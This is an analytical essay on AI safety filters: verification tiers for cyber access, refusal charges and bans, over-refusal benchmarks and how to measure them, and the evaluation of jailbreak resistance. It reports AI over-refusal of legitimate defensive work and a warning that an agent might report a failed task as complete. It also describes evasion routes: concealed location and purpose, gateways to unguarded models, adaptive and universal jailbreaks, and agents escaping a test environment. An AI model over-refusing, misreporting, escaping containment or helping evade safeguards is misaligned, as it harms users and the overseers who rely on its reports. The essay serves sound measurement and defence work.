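Suppose 1% of the people who ask a model for exploit code are attackers, the rest are defenders, and a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm. The filter should then block any group in which more than about 0.1% are attackers, so it should block everyone. Now suppose an identity check approves 90% of defenders and 2% of attackers. Only 0.02% of the approved group are attackers, so the filter can let that group through. If the check approved 10% of attackers, their share would be 0.11%, and the operator should keep the block. With the 2% approval rate, the share of attackers among people without approval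 rises from 1% to 9%. As with device tokens, defenders who fail the check or never apply look more suspicious than before.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* relaxes the company's cyber safeguards for security professionals. In October 2026, Anthropic replaced the program's single level of access with three.

| Tier | Who may apply | What it unblocks | Target time for a decision |
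|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether a flaw is real | Two days |
| Red Team | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised break-in tests, exploit writing, offensive tools | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | None |

Individuals show a passport or similar photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations give their registration details, describe their security work and confirm that they protect their accounts, for example by replacing API keys (the passwords that software uses) at least every seven days. The Red Team tier adds background checks and proof of real testing work. A small testing firm can qualify with an accreditation or a recent credit for finding a published flaw. Without either, it needs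 a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and a recent report, contract or client reference. A self-employed tester with no such credit therefore can't qualify.

Approval covers independent bug hunting and work on the applicant's own systems. A firm that tests its clients' systems needs a further approval, which takes about a week, for each service. Extortion and the mass destruction of data remain forbidden in every tier, and the biology safeguards do not change.

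Members must also let Anthropic store their data to look for misuse. Organisations with an existing exemption for Fable or Mythos models can keep it. The rule was stricter in April 2026, when Anthropic's application form, *Cyber Use Case*, excluded organisations whose contracts barred Anthropic from storing their data.

In another October version of the programme's page, Anthropic promised a decision within seven business days and listed reasons for rejection. It may turn down an organisation because it can't confirm what the organisation does, because of the legal environment the organisation works in, or because the organisation's main customers are military, intelligence or police bodies. Some of these reasons have little to do with the applicant's own conduct.

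Approved users still run into blocks. Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), an email sent in September under the older rules, allows basic break-in tests and bug hunting for the uses the applicant described. It keeps the block on ransomware and command-and-control infrastructure, the servers attackers use to direct hijacked machines. It also warns that the safeguards may stop legitimate work and offers a form for reporting such mistakes.

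### OpenAI's programme

OpenAI's counterpart is Trusted Access for Cyber, which it now runs under the name Daybreak. Individuals go through a government ID check and a customer check like those banks use, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Since September 1, 2026, they have also needed a passkey stored on a physical device, which makes a verified account harder to steal or share. Organisations may have to describe their security capabilities and planned defensive work. OpenAI says approval isn't automatic, and it doesn't appear to publish a target time for decisions.

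Botcrawl's *OpenAI Expands Trusted Access for Cyber With GPT-5.4-Cyber for Verified Defenders* reports that the model offered to approved users refuses legitimate security work less often. It can also examine compiled programs for flaws, which Anthropic's default safeguards block.

OpenAI doesn't expect its checks to prevent all misuse, and the contract adds a financial deterrent. If a customer's use of the access breaks the programme's terms and harms someone else, the customer has to cover OpenAI's resulting liabilities, without the usual cap. This moves part of the cost of undetected misuse onto the customer responsible, but a small firm may be unable to take on that risk.

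Neither company appears to have published how many applications it approves, how many defenders it wrongly rejects or how many approved users turn out to be attackers. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the approved group falls below the cut-off in a calculation like the one above.

Applicants' experiences vary. AppSec Santa (2026) reports that its researcher ran into Claude's safeguards one morning and had Anthropic's approval that afternoon. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a security researcher at a large company reports that Anthropic approved them instantly but OpenAI rejected their personal application, even though the ID check had succeeded. OpenAI's support staff said they couldn't escalate the case. Two accounts can't establish an error rate, but the second describes a false positive that the applicant couldn't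 correct.

### Paying for a refusal

Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains what developers pay when a classifier blocks a request to the company's API. If the block comes before any output, Anthropic charges for the request when the category is biology, frontier AI development, or attempts to extract the model's private reasoning, but not when it is cybersecurity or general harms. If the classifier stops an answer partway through, the developer pays for the input and the text produced so far, whatever the category.

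Anthropic says the charge is meant to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. It applies the charge only where it measures low volumes of false positives. But a low volume can still be a high rate. Few people ask about virology, so the number of false positives can stay small even if the classifier blocks most virologists every day.

If a request contains 2,000 tokens and a million tokens cost $10, each refusal costs two cents. An attacker whose 100,000 probes all fail pays $2,000 instead of nothing, while a user who is blocked twice a month pays four cents. At the same price, the median search of 261,000 queries in Lowd and Meek's spam experiment would cost about $5,200. Such sums might discourage a hobbyist, but not a government agency or a criminal who pays with a stolen card.

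The gap between an attacker's total charges and a user's narrows when the attacker sends shorter requests. If the attacker cuts each probe to 200 tokens, the total falls to $200. A biologist who has loaded 200,000 tokens of research papers into a conversation pays $2 for one refusal, a thousand times what the attacker pays per block. To limit repeat charges, Anthropic's automatic fallback tries to send the rest of a flagged conversation straight to the weaker model for about an hour.

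If 50,000 users were each wrongly blocked twice a month, their small charges would add up to as much in a month as the attacker pays for 100,000 probes. This is a reason to exempt cybersecurity from the charges, since its classifiers often flag ordinary programming. The exemption also means that someone probing the cyber classifier pays nothing for attempts it blocks immediately.

Google may charge for refusals more broadly. In *Issue*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user complains that Gemini 3.1 Pro writes out its refusals and Google bills for every token, whereas the previous model blocked unsafe prompts for free.

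### Rate limits, bans and appeals

Other measures also weigh more heavily on someone who triggers many blocks. The table applies invented rules to the same attacker and user.

| Measure | Assumption | Attacker with 100,000 blocked probes | User blocked twice a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge | 2 cents per block | $2,000 | 4 cents a month |
| Rate limit | 1,000 requests a day per account | 100 days, or one day with 100 accounts | Two requests used up |
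| Ban | After 10 blocks in a month; a new account costs $5 | 10,000 accounts, or $50,000 | 1 in 21,500 risk each month |
| Appeal | 10 minutes of work, at $7.50 an hour | $125,000 to appeal every block | $2.50 a month |

Anthropic counts refused requests towards its rate limits, including those it doesn't charge for. A rate limit only slows attackers down or makes them use more accounts, but a ban sets them back further because they lose the account. If every new account needed a stolen identity costing $100, the bans in the table would cost attackers $1 million instead of $50,000, so identity checks and bans reinforce each other.

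The risk of a wrongful ban is small if a user's blocks occur independently and average two a month, but a penetration tester who triggers five a day would lose the account on the second day. Bans can also come too late. During a ten-day investigation of one espionage campaign, Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, so the attackers may have been able to keep using the others.

In this example, an appeal costs the honest user over 60 times as much as the charge. Appealing is worth the effort mainly when the same block would keep happening. An attacker has little reason to appeal every block but might appeal a few with a convincing story, so reviewers need better evidence than the classifier had.

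### When Hugging Face asked for help

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's staff wanted to use language models to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), they first tried commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands and exploit code.

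The team switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download, and ran it on their own computers. They finished the analysis in hours, when it would usually have taken days, and the credentials in the log never left the company. Fortune (2026) quotes a later report in which Hugging Face named Anthropic's Opus and Fable as the models that "refused a large part of that work". Hugging Face nevertheless wrote that its experience wasn't an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

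In *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger thezvi blames Hugging Face for not joining Anthropic's verification programme beforehand. But the July version of the programme covered only Opus and Sonnet, and Anthropic required members to let it keep their data. Approval might have unblocked Opus but not Fable, and Anthropic would have stored a log containing stolen credentials. Some of the analysis might still have been blocked, because the log also contained material from the attackers' command-and-control system.

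The new Defense tier explicitly covers incident response. Its two-day target is still slow for an intrusion like this one, which lasted about four days, so defenders need approval before an attack begins. Rob T. Lee, a co-author of a post-mortem on the breach, goes further in a post for the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, writing that "an exception process is not a fallback; a tested model is." He advises companies to test a downloadable model with strong cyber skills before they need one.

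### Criminals don't have to apply

In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a software engineer describes asking Claude Code to look for security problems in his own product. It found one that needed a one-line fix, but its safeguards then stopped the work. He objected to waiting days for an exemption, handing over his passport and losing control of his data, with no guarantee of approval. He used GLM 5.3 instead, which confirmed the flaw, helped fix it and checked the repair. He points out that criminals can use unguarded models without asking anyone for permission.

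Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, calls the time that defenders lose to refusals a "safety penalty". It argues that this penalty was once worth accepting because the models that refused were better at reasoning than downloadable ones, but that downloadable models have since closed most of the gap. It recommends that companies count the refusals they receive and consider a gateway that automatically sends refused prompts to an unrestricted model they control, although attackers can build the same gateway.

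How strong this objection is depends on how much better the guarded model is than the best unguarded alternative. Under the cost rule, a miss should count only the harm beyond what an attacker could do with that alternative. If the alternative gives an attacker 90% as much help, the harm counted for a miss in the opening example falls from 1,000 units to 100. The cut-off then rises from 0.1% to about 1%, and blocking the unverified group is barely worthwhile.

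Hugging Face's experience shows that a downloadable model can analyse an attack log well, but not that it can write new exploits as well as the most capable guarded models. The objection is therefore strongest against blocks on reading logs and repairing one's own code, and weaker against blocks on developing new attacks.

### Users who hid their location or purpose

Attackers can also evade checks on who is asking. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including possible biological misuse. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* describes a researcher in an unsupported region who used an automatically generated account and reached Claude through computers in the United States. Other requests came through a platform that served many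 life scientists, including virologists with ties to civilian and military institutions.

The researchers also obscured the purpose of their work to avoid Claude's safeguards. One scientist wanted help with a grant proposal to modify the chikungunya virus and study how it spreads and escapes the immune system. Such work can have legitimate uses. The television station KEYT reports that Anthropic called the people in its case studies "working scientists" and couldn't be certain that they intended harm. Anthropic closed the accounts because the research was sensitive and the researchers had concealed its purpose.

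These users had disguised their locations and aims, but neither report describes anyone deceiving a passport check. Such a check could have exposed the automatically generated account, but it would have been less effective against a scientist with a genuine passport and a real laboratory who misstated the purpose of the research.

A shared platform may also appear to Anthropic as one customer when hundreds of people use it. Banning it would cut them all off, but trusting it would mean trusting users Anthropic has never checked. For now, the cyber programme avoids this problem by excluding products that let a member's own customers prompt the model.

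## Measuring the burden on legitimate users

Researchers and companies have two main ways to measure how often filters turn away legitimate users. They send a model harmless prompts that look dangerous and count the refusals, or they count how often a filter flags real traffic. A model can refuse a quarter of the prompts in a benchmark of the first kind and still turn away well under 1% of its users' requests.

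### Harmless prompts that look dangerous

*XSTest* (2023), by Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, contains 250 harmless questions that share words with dangerous ones, 25 for each of ten types. One type uses words with a second meaning, such as "coke", and others cover violence in video games or the private details of fictional characters. A model that never refused anything would get a perfect score on these, so the test also includes 200 unsafe questions, made by changing a few words in the harmless ones. For example, a question about killing a Python process becomes one about killing a person.

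Researchers read every reply and classed it as full compliance, full refusal or partial refusal, in which the model both refuses and helps. In 2023 Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the harmless questions and partly refused another 21.6%. Without its system prompt (the instructions given before each conversation), these figures fell to 14% and 15.6%. Adding safety instructions to a Mistral model made it less willing to answer unsafe questions, but also raised its full refusals of harmless ones from 0.8% to 9.6%.

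OR-Bench extends the approach to 80,000 prompts in ten categories. OR-Bench's developers found that models with stronger safety training tended to refuse more harmless prompts, according to *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026). FalseReject is a newer benchmark of the same kind. For *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), Jordan sent prompts from these and other benchmarks to six models in August 2026. Jordan counted a reply as a refusal only if two language models from other companies both judged it to be one.

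| Benchmark | Prompts | Refusals written by the six models | Written by Claude Opus 5 | Blocked by Opus 5's separate classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 0.4–2.8% | 0.4% | 1.2% |
| OR-Bench-Hard | 1,319 | 6.2–32.8% | 6.2% | 17.4% |
| FalseReject | 1,187 | 15.2–45.2% | 15.7% | 13.0% |

XSTest is now too easy to separate current models, since refusal rates of 0.4% and 2.8% correspond to one and seven refused prompts. On OR-Bench-Hard, Opus 5 wrote the fewest refusals of the six models. Including the classifier's blocks raises its rate to 23.6%, the third highest, so counting only written refusals would miss most of the burden.

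The results also depend on who decides what is harmless. PHTest, another benchmark, contains 2,027 prompts labelled harmless and 1,149 labelled controversial. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 5.7% of the first group and 20.1% of the second. A team that considered all of them harmless would report a refusal rate of 10.9%.

A low refusal rate is desirable only if the model still refuses dangerous requests. Weidener and colleagues wrote 47 protein-design tasks in three versions, which differ mainly in whether the target protein is harmless, borderline or dual-use. Refusal rates across 19 models ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. The researchers also calculated Youden's J, the detection rate minus the false positive rate, which is zero for a model that refuses everything or nothing. Grok 4.20 had the highest score, 0.787, but ranked seventh by refusal rate. However, the dual-use prompts also describe research,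 so a model can raise its score by refusing some requests that a legitimate scientist might make.

The benchmarks consist of prompts chosen to look dangerous, so none of these percentages describes ordinary traffic. If one request in 1,000 resembled the prompts in OR-Bench-Hard, refusing 23.6% of those requests would add only about 0.024 percentage points to a service's overall refusal rate.

### Deciding what counts as a refusal

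Reading replies by hand is practical for 250 prompts but not for 80,000. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) describes three automated methods: searching for phrases such as "I cannot", training a classifier, and asking a language model to judge.

Phrase matching takes little compute and is easy to reproduce, but its accuracy varies. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) defends its use by citing a comparison in which phrase matching came close to human judgement on XSTest. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), it matched human labels on 90.0% of XSTest replies, while a trained classifier matched them on 96.3%. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) reports a much worse result on 200 replies from 32 models. Phrase matching missed 41 of the 94 refusals, mostly because the models had declined indirectly.

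These differences probably come from how each model words its refusals. In 2023 nearly all of GPT-4's full refusals on XSTest used the same short sentence, which is easy to search for. Newer models vary their wording more. Across all the prompts in Jordan's test, including harmful ones, phrase matching put GPT-5 mini's refusal rate at 32.8%, while the judges put it at 20.9%, because the model often opened with a refusal and then answered. For Opus 5, whose refusals sound more conversational, phrase matching gave 7.0% and the judges 11.5%. GPT-5 mini therefore seems to refuse 4.7 times as often as Opus 5 by phrase matching, but 1.8 times as often according to the judges.

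Even people find partial refusals hard to classify. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), two annotators agreed on 97% of full refusals but only 49% of partial ones. Counting partial answers as refusals can raise the measured refusal rate considerably. Across all three risk levels in RefusalBench, it raises the models' rate from 30.2% to 47.3%.

### When rewording changes the answer

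A refusal rate doesn't show whether a user could have got an answer by rephrasing the question. Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan, in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025), studied this with ParaGuard, a collection of about 10,000 prompts. They took 2,000 prompts from existing benchmarks, had each reworded five times, and used software to check that the meaning and level of risk stayed similar.

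For each refused prompt, the researchers found the five most similar prompts that the model had answered. They compared it with each of these on word representations, the model's next-word probabilities and how predictable the text was to the model. They call a refusal severely confused if the average score from these comparisons is at least 0.75. Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B both refused about 4.7% of the prompts, but 40.9% of Mistral's refusals were severely confused, compared with 0.4% of Qwen's.

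This gap exaggerates the difference between the models, whose average scores were 0.737 for Mistral and 0.670 for Qwen. Mistral's scores cluster just below the cut-off, so a small difference in the average moves many refusals across it. The score also doesn't measure how often rewording a refused prompt produced an answer, which is what a user would want to know. Most of the models are old, and the researchers identified refusals by phrase matching.

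Some refusals also change without any rewording. Jordan took the harmless prompts each model had refused and sent them to it four more times. Between 1.9% and 15.0% of these prompts got a mix of answers and refusals by the study's standard count, and between 22% and 35% did by its loosest count. Researchers testing the effect of rewording therefore need to repeat the original prompt as well, unless they use settings that make the model's replies repeatable, as Anonto and colleagues did. When a refusal is unstable, a legitimate user only has to try again, but an attacker can do so just as easily.

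### Labelling a sample of live traffic

A count of flags on live traffic covers what people actually ask, but it mixes mistakes with justified flags, as in the 0.05% that Anthropic reported for its shadow deployment. To estimate the false positive rate, an operator has to have people review some of the flagged requests. If b is the base rate, then

false positive rate = flag rate × share of flags that are wrong / (1 − b)

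Suppose reviewers check 200 randomly chosen flagged requests and find that 190 were legitimate. If the filter flags 0.05% of all requests and very few requests are harmful, the false positive rate is about 0.0475%. The 95% confidence interval for the legitimate share of flagged requests is about 91% to 97%, so even this small sample gives a fairly precise estimate. If the operator sampled from all traffic instead, it would need to review about 400,000 requests to find 200 flagged ones.

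Reviewers often see only the text that the filter processed, so they can judge whether a request fits the written policy but not whether the user was legitimate. Users also lose some privacy when their requests are reviewed.

Some developers set their thresholds using public collections of conversations, such as WildChat, before they have live traffic. Anthropic's rebuilt version of its older system refused a somewhat smaller share of live queries than of WildChat, but the difference could be much larger on a specialised product. Suppose a filter flags 2% of biologists' requests and 0.05% of everyone else's. If biologists send 1% of the requests in the public collection, the filter flags about 0.07% of that collection. On a product where they send 20%, the same threshold flags 0.44% of requests, more than six times as much.

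### From requests to people

A false positive rate per request seems small to someone who makes one request and much larger to someone who makes hundreds. With a rate of f and n legitimate requests, the chance of at least one wrongful block is

P = 1 − (1 − f)^n

if errors are independent. At a rate of 0.05%, a person who makes 200 requests has a 9.5% chance of being blocked at least once. But errors tend to fall repeatedly on the same people. The table compares errors spread evenly over all users with the same number of errors concentrated on 1% of them, where everyone makes 200 requests.

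| | Spread evenly | Concentrated on 1% of users |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate per request | 0.05% for everyone | 5% for the 1%, none for the rest |
| Users blocked at least once | 9.5% | 1% |
| Average number of blocks for those users | about 1 | 10 |

Concentrated errors affect fewer people but can make the service useless to them. In RefusalBench, three of the 19 models refused more than half of the legitimate biology prompts, which suggests how severe the problem can be for one profession. An operator can reveal the pattern by reporting how many users are blocked once, five times or ten times, and what kind of work they do.

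### What a small sample can't rule out

Rare errors are also hard to measure. If a filter makes no mistakes in n independent trials, the highest error rate still compatible with that result at 95% confidence satisfies

(1 − f)^n = 0.05

which gives f ≈ 3/n. A filter that wrongly flags none of 5,000 harmless requests could therefore still have a false positive rate of about 0.06%. A filter with a true rate of 0.05% would pass such a test without a mistake about 8% of the time. An operator needs about 30,000 trials without an error to show that the rate is below 0.01%. On XSTest's 250 prompts, a perfect score is compatible with a rate of 1.2%.

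Comparing two filters takes even more data. An operator would need about 700,000 harmless requests for each filter to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the false-positive rate from 0.05% to 0.04% at the usual 5% significance level. These calculations assume the requests are independent, so 5,000 messages from 500 conversations provide less evidence than 5,000 from different people.

### Student defenders and attack vocabulary

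Researchers can know that requests are legitimate by collecting them in a setting where everyone has a legitimate purpose. At the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. In *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), Campbell, Kale and colleagues at Scale AI analysed 2,390 exchanges between the students and language models and counted 291 refusals, or 12.2%.

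| Task | Share refused |
|---|---|
| System hardening (making settings more secure) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of requests, GPT-4o refused 10.2% and Llama 3.3 70B refused 6.6%. All three models date from 2024, so these rates don't describe current models, although Hugging Face's experience in July 2026 shows that newer safeguards can also block defenders. The paper's text doesn't give the number of prompts for each task, so some of the higher task rates may be based on very few prompts.

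The models refused 30.5% of prompts that contained words such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell", and 11.2% of the others, a ratio of 2.72. Campbell and colleagues sorted real prompts by keyword, so those with attack words may also have asked for riskier things, although the paper calls the two groups semantically equivalent. The percentages imply that only about 120 prompts contained the words. A classifier that used only attack words and claims of authorisation predicted refusals poorly, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.572 (0.5 is chance). One that used the meaning of the whole prompt reached 0.827.

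Telling the model about the competition didn't seem to reduce refusals. The model refused 21.8% of prompts that mentioned authorisation, for example by saying that the user was on the defending team, compared with 11.6% of the rest. The refusal rate was highest, at 50%, for prompts with both authorisation wording and attack words, but the published percentages imply only about ten such prompts.

When the researchers rewrote prompts to remove the authorisation wording, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. They take this as a sign that models treat claims of authorisation as an attempted jailbreak. But if they rewrote only the refused prompts, as they describe, the rate could not have risen. The models might also have accepted some of those prompts if resent unchanged. A stronger test would rewrite the accepted prompts too and resend all the originals unchanged.

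The study identified refusals by matching phrases, including warnings such as "could be used for", which can appear in a helpful answer. Three of the researchers labelled 200 replies to check the method. The method agreed with their labels 80% of the time, but it counted 50% of the replies as refusals, while they counted 35%. These figures imply that 35 of the 100 replies it counted as refusals were not refusals, and that it missed five refusals among the other 100. The researchers conclude that the published rates are upper bounds, but this doesn't necessarily follow, because the method also missed some refusals.

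Since the method flagged only 12.2% of the full dataset, the 200 replies can't be typical of it. If the same error rates held in the full dataset, the true refusal rate would be

0.122 × 0.65 + 0.878 × 0.05 = 12.3%

The missed refusals would cancel out the replies wrongly flagged as refusals, because there are so many more unflagged replies. The total could therefore be about right even if the method often flagged the wrong replies, but those errors would make comparisons between tasks less reliable. It is also unclear what the total includes. In *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (2026), Campbell describes the 12.2% as outright refusals and says vague, unusable answers would raise it, but the paper says such answers are already included.

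### Unequal error rates between groups

Error rates can also depend on how people write. In 2019 Sap and colleagues found that classifiers trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. In 2023 Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors of AI-written text. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of essays written for a test of non-native English speakers, but they classified almost all essays by American eighth-graders correctly. Many detectors treat predictable wording as a sign of AI, and people writing in a second language often use a smaller vocabulary, which makes their wording more predictable. Both studies tested older systems, but tests of language models from 2026 show similar gaps.

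Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna, in *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026), gave five models 520 harmless and 210 harmful prompts in Arabizi, Arabic written in Latin letters.

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 7B | 45.0% | 70.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 49.6% | 83.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 14.6% | 22.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.3% | 30.0% |
| Fanar 9B | 3.3% | 43.8% |

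ALLaM and Llama refused almost half of the harmless Arabizi prompts, while the other three models refused fewer than half of the harmful ones. Depending on the model, people who write in Arabizi can therefore get too many refusals or too little protection. Extra safety training with examples translated into standard Arabic raised Llama's refusals of harmful Arabizi prompts to 88.6%, but also raised its refusals of harmless ones to 57.1%.

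The prompts were synthetic, and two reviewers rated only 22 of 30 sampled Arabizi prompts as natural or mostly natural. The classifier that identified refusals was right 77.5% of the time on Arabizi and between 87.5% and 95.0% on other forms of Arabic. The measurements are therefore least reliable for Arabizi, which had some of the highest error rates.

Researchers can also change only the people named in a request and compare the refusals. *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor* (2026) did this with requests for jokes and found that refusals depended on which group was joking about which. The strongest differences remained when a second language model judged the replies. But a joke can be more hurtful in one direction than the other, so an unequal refusal rate isn't always a mistake.

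An overall false positive rate can hide a large gap between groups. If 2% of a service's legitimate requests are in Arabizi and the filter wrongly refuses 45% of those but only 1% of the rest, the overall rate is 1.9%. A random sample of 5,000 legitimate requests would include only about 100 in Arabizi. Even if the filter made no mistakes on those 100, its false positive rate for the group could be 3%. An operator therefore has to collect extra data from smaller groups to measure their error rates well.

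### Costs that a rate leaves out

A false positive rate gives equal weight to a refusal that a user gets around in ten seconds and one that ends a day's work. Weidener and colleagues point out that in automated research, one refusal can stop the whole process. If each of ten steps had an independent 5% chance of refusal, about 40% of runs would fail. Campbell and colleagues warn that a security agent might fail at a task but report it as complete, leaving the system exposed. They say they compared teams' refusal rates with competition scores, but the paper's text gives no result, so it doesn't show whether refusals lowered any team's score.

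An operator could measure such losses by comparing users it has wrongly blocked with similar users whom a shadow deployment flagged but didn't stop. If 60% of the blocked users and 80% of the others finished their task, blocking would account for a loss of about 20 percentage points. Searles and colleagues measured this kind of abandonment with CAPTCHAs, but the refusal benchmarks don't track what users do after the model replies.

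Lost trust is harder to measure because people who expect a refusal may stop asking. Like moderation mistakes that nobody appeals, these losses leave no record. They can even make the filter look better. In the earlier example, all the false positives fell on 1% of users. If half of those users left the service, the filter's false positive rate would fall from 0.05% to about 0.025%, although the filter hadn't changed. Anonto and colleagues also warn that false refusals can push developers to loosen safety rules. If that happens, false positives would indirectly cause some of the harm that the filter was meant to prevent.

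## Measuring how hard a filter is to evade

To measure how hard a filter is to evade, a developer needs people or programs that try to break that particular filter. The filter's miss rate depends on attackers, who study it and change what they send, while its false positive rate depends on what legitimate users ask, which changes slowly.

### Why old attacks flatter a filter

The easiest test is to run a stored list of attacks that worked in the past. But developers often train a defence on those attacks or on similar ones, so a good result may show only that the defence recognises them.

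Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences for language models with adaptive attacks. Some of the defences target jailbreaks and others prompt injections, instructions that an attacker hides in text a model reads for someone else. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues adjusted general search methods to each defence and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. One defence let through 2% of a fixed set of attacks but 96% of the adaptive ones.

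Four of the 12 defences were stand-alone filters. The adaptive attack succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of them and 71% of the time against the fourth. Many of the successful inputs looked like ordinary text, so the filters couldn't have caught them without producing many more false positives.

Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants. On a subset of the tests, the participants broke every defence, while an automated search succeeded in 69% of cases. The participants had an advantage because they succeeded as a group if any one of them did. The researchers wanted to know whether each defence could fail, not how much effort that took, and they warn against using their success rates to rank the defences.

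A defence can also make a model more resistant to one attack and less resistant to another. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) compared a small open model with a version given extra safety training. The training cut one automated attack's success rate from 98% to 75% but raised another's from 36% to 67%. A developer who ran only one of these attacks would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.

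### What a test should state about the attacker

An attack's success rate means little unless the testers say what the attacker knew. Nasr and colleagues distinguish attackers who can inspect a model's internals, those who can see its scores, and those who see only its final output. Knowing a defence's design also helps the attacker. An attack on one defence that relied on a hidden check succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of the check and 95% with it. In the tests of filters, the attacker could see each filter's confidence score, which, as in Lowd and Meek's spam experiments, reveals more than a yes or no. Many commercial services would hide that score.

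The number of attempts a test allows matters just as much. If each try has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 tries has a 63% chance of at least one success. A developer could report either figure for the same defence. Ehghaghi and colleagues compare a model that complies on the first attempt with one that complies only on the tenth. If the test allows ten attempts, both have an attack success rate of 100%.

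Testers should also state how long the attackers worked, what tools they had, and how much money they could spend or earn, because a volunteer working for one evening and a specialist working for a $35,000 reward are unlikely to find the same weaknesses.

### Four measures of difficulty

Researchers use several measures of how hard a defence is to evade, and each can mislead in a different way.

| Measure | How to calculate it | What can distort it |
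|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | Successful attempts divided by all attempts | The choice of attacks, and how many tries count as one attempt |
| Discoveries per thousand attempts | Distinct working attacks divided by attempts, times 1,000 | Automated attackers can send many poor attempts |
| Hours to first discovery | Time worked before someone finds an attack that works | The attackers' skill, and how many people search at once |
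| Cost per success | Average spending per attempt divided by attack success rate | Prices, tools and the value put on people's time |

The last formula was also used earlier for CAPTCHAs. *TRACE* (2026), a paper on attacks that span several turns of conversation, divides the result by the cost of attacking the same model without a defence. Suppose an attacker spends 10 cents per attempt on the undefended model and succeeds 80% of the time, so each success costs 12.5 cents. If a filter raises the spending to $2 per attempt and cuts the success rate to 5%, each success costs $40, or 320 times as much.

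A universal jailbreak lowers the attacker's cost per harmful answer, because the attacker pays to find it once and can then reuse it. If it costs $5,000 to find and produces 1,000 harmful answers before the developer blocks it, each answer costs about $5. Blocking it sooner raises that cost, because the attacker gets fewer answers from it.

Ehghaghi and colleagues measure attacks in computing operations instead of dollars, so changes in prices don't affect their results. But their total includes the operations of the model under attack, so a larger model looks harder to break partly because it takes more computing power to run.

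### The price of a universal jailbreak

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, which the nonprofit FAR.AI published in July 2026, Timm, Struppek and colleagues estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak for several leading models. They broke mostly public techniques into 67 components, then tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 that an experienced red-teamer had chosen. They called a combination universal if it got harmful help with at least 75% of 72 requests in one of five areas, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks.

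| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert choices | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The $14,000 figure comes from FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), and is a statistical lower bound. Even if 1,000 random combinations all fail, the success rate could be about three in 1,000, so a longer search might find something.

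The estimates apply to an attacker who has FAR.AI's software and searches at random. Against Grok 4.5, the random search needed about 16 combinations per universal jailbreak and the expert needed 1.3. At the same cost per combination, the expert would spend about $5, plus the value of their time. An attacker without the software would have to build something similar first.

Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adjust to a model's replies because these take far more resources to run. Their test is therefore a very large fixed list of attacks. It can show that a defence is weak, but a model that passes may still fail against an adaptive attacker.

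Grading errors affect the counts as well. Timm and colleagues compared their automated grader with human labels on 600 responses. The grader wrongly counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of the real successes. If s is a jailbreak's true success rate and these errors apply evenly, then

measured success rate = 0.764 × s + 0.023 × (1 − s)

A jailbreak that actually works on 90% of requests would score about 69%, below the 75% cut-off. To reach the cut-off, it would have to work on about 98%. The number of universal jailbreaks could therefore be well above the published figure. Timm and colleagues believe the errors are similar enough across models to leave the ranking unchanged.

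### Comparing filters at the same false positive rate

An operator can make any filter look stronger by lowering its threshold. At the extreme, a filter that blocks everything has an attack success rate of zero. In the earlier example with normally distributed scores, lowering the threshold from 2 to 1 cuts the share of harmful requests that get through from 16% to 2.3%, but it also makes the classifier flag seven times as many legitimate requests. Someone who saw only the attack results might conclude that the operator had switched to a much better classifier.

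To compare two filters fairly, testers should run both on the same harmless traffic, adjust the thresholds until both filters flag the same share of it, and then attack them. The traffic should resemble what the users they care about would send.

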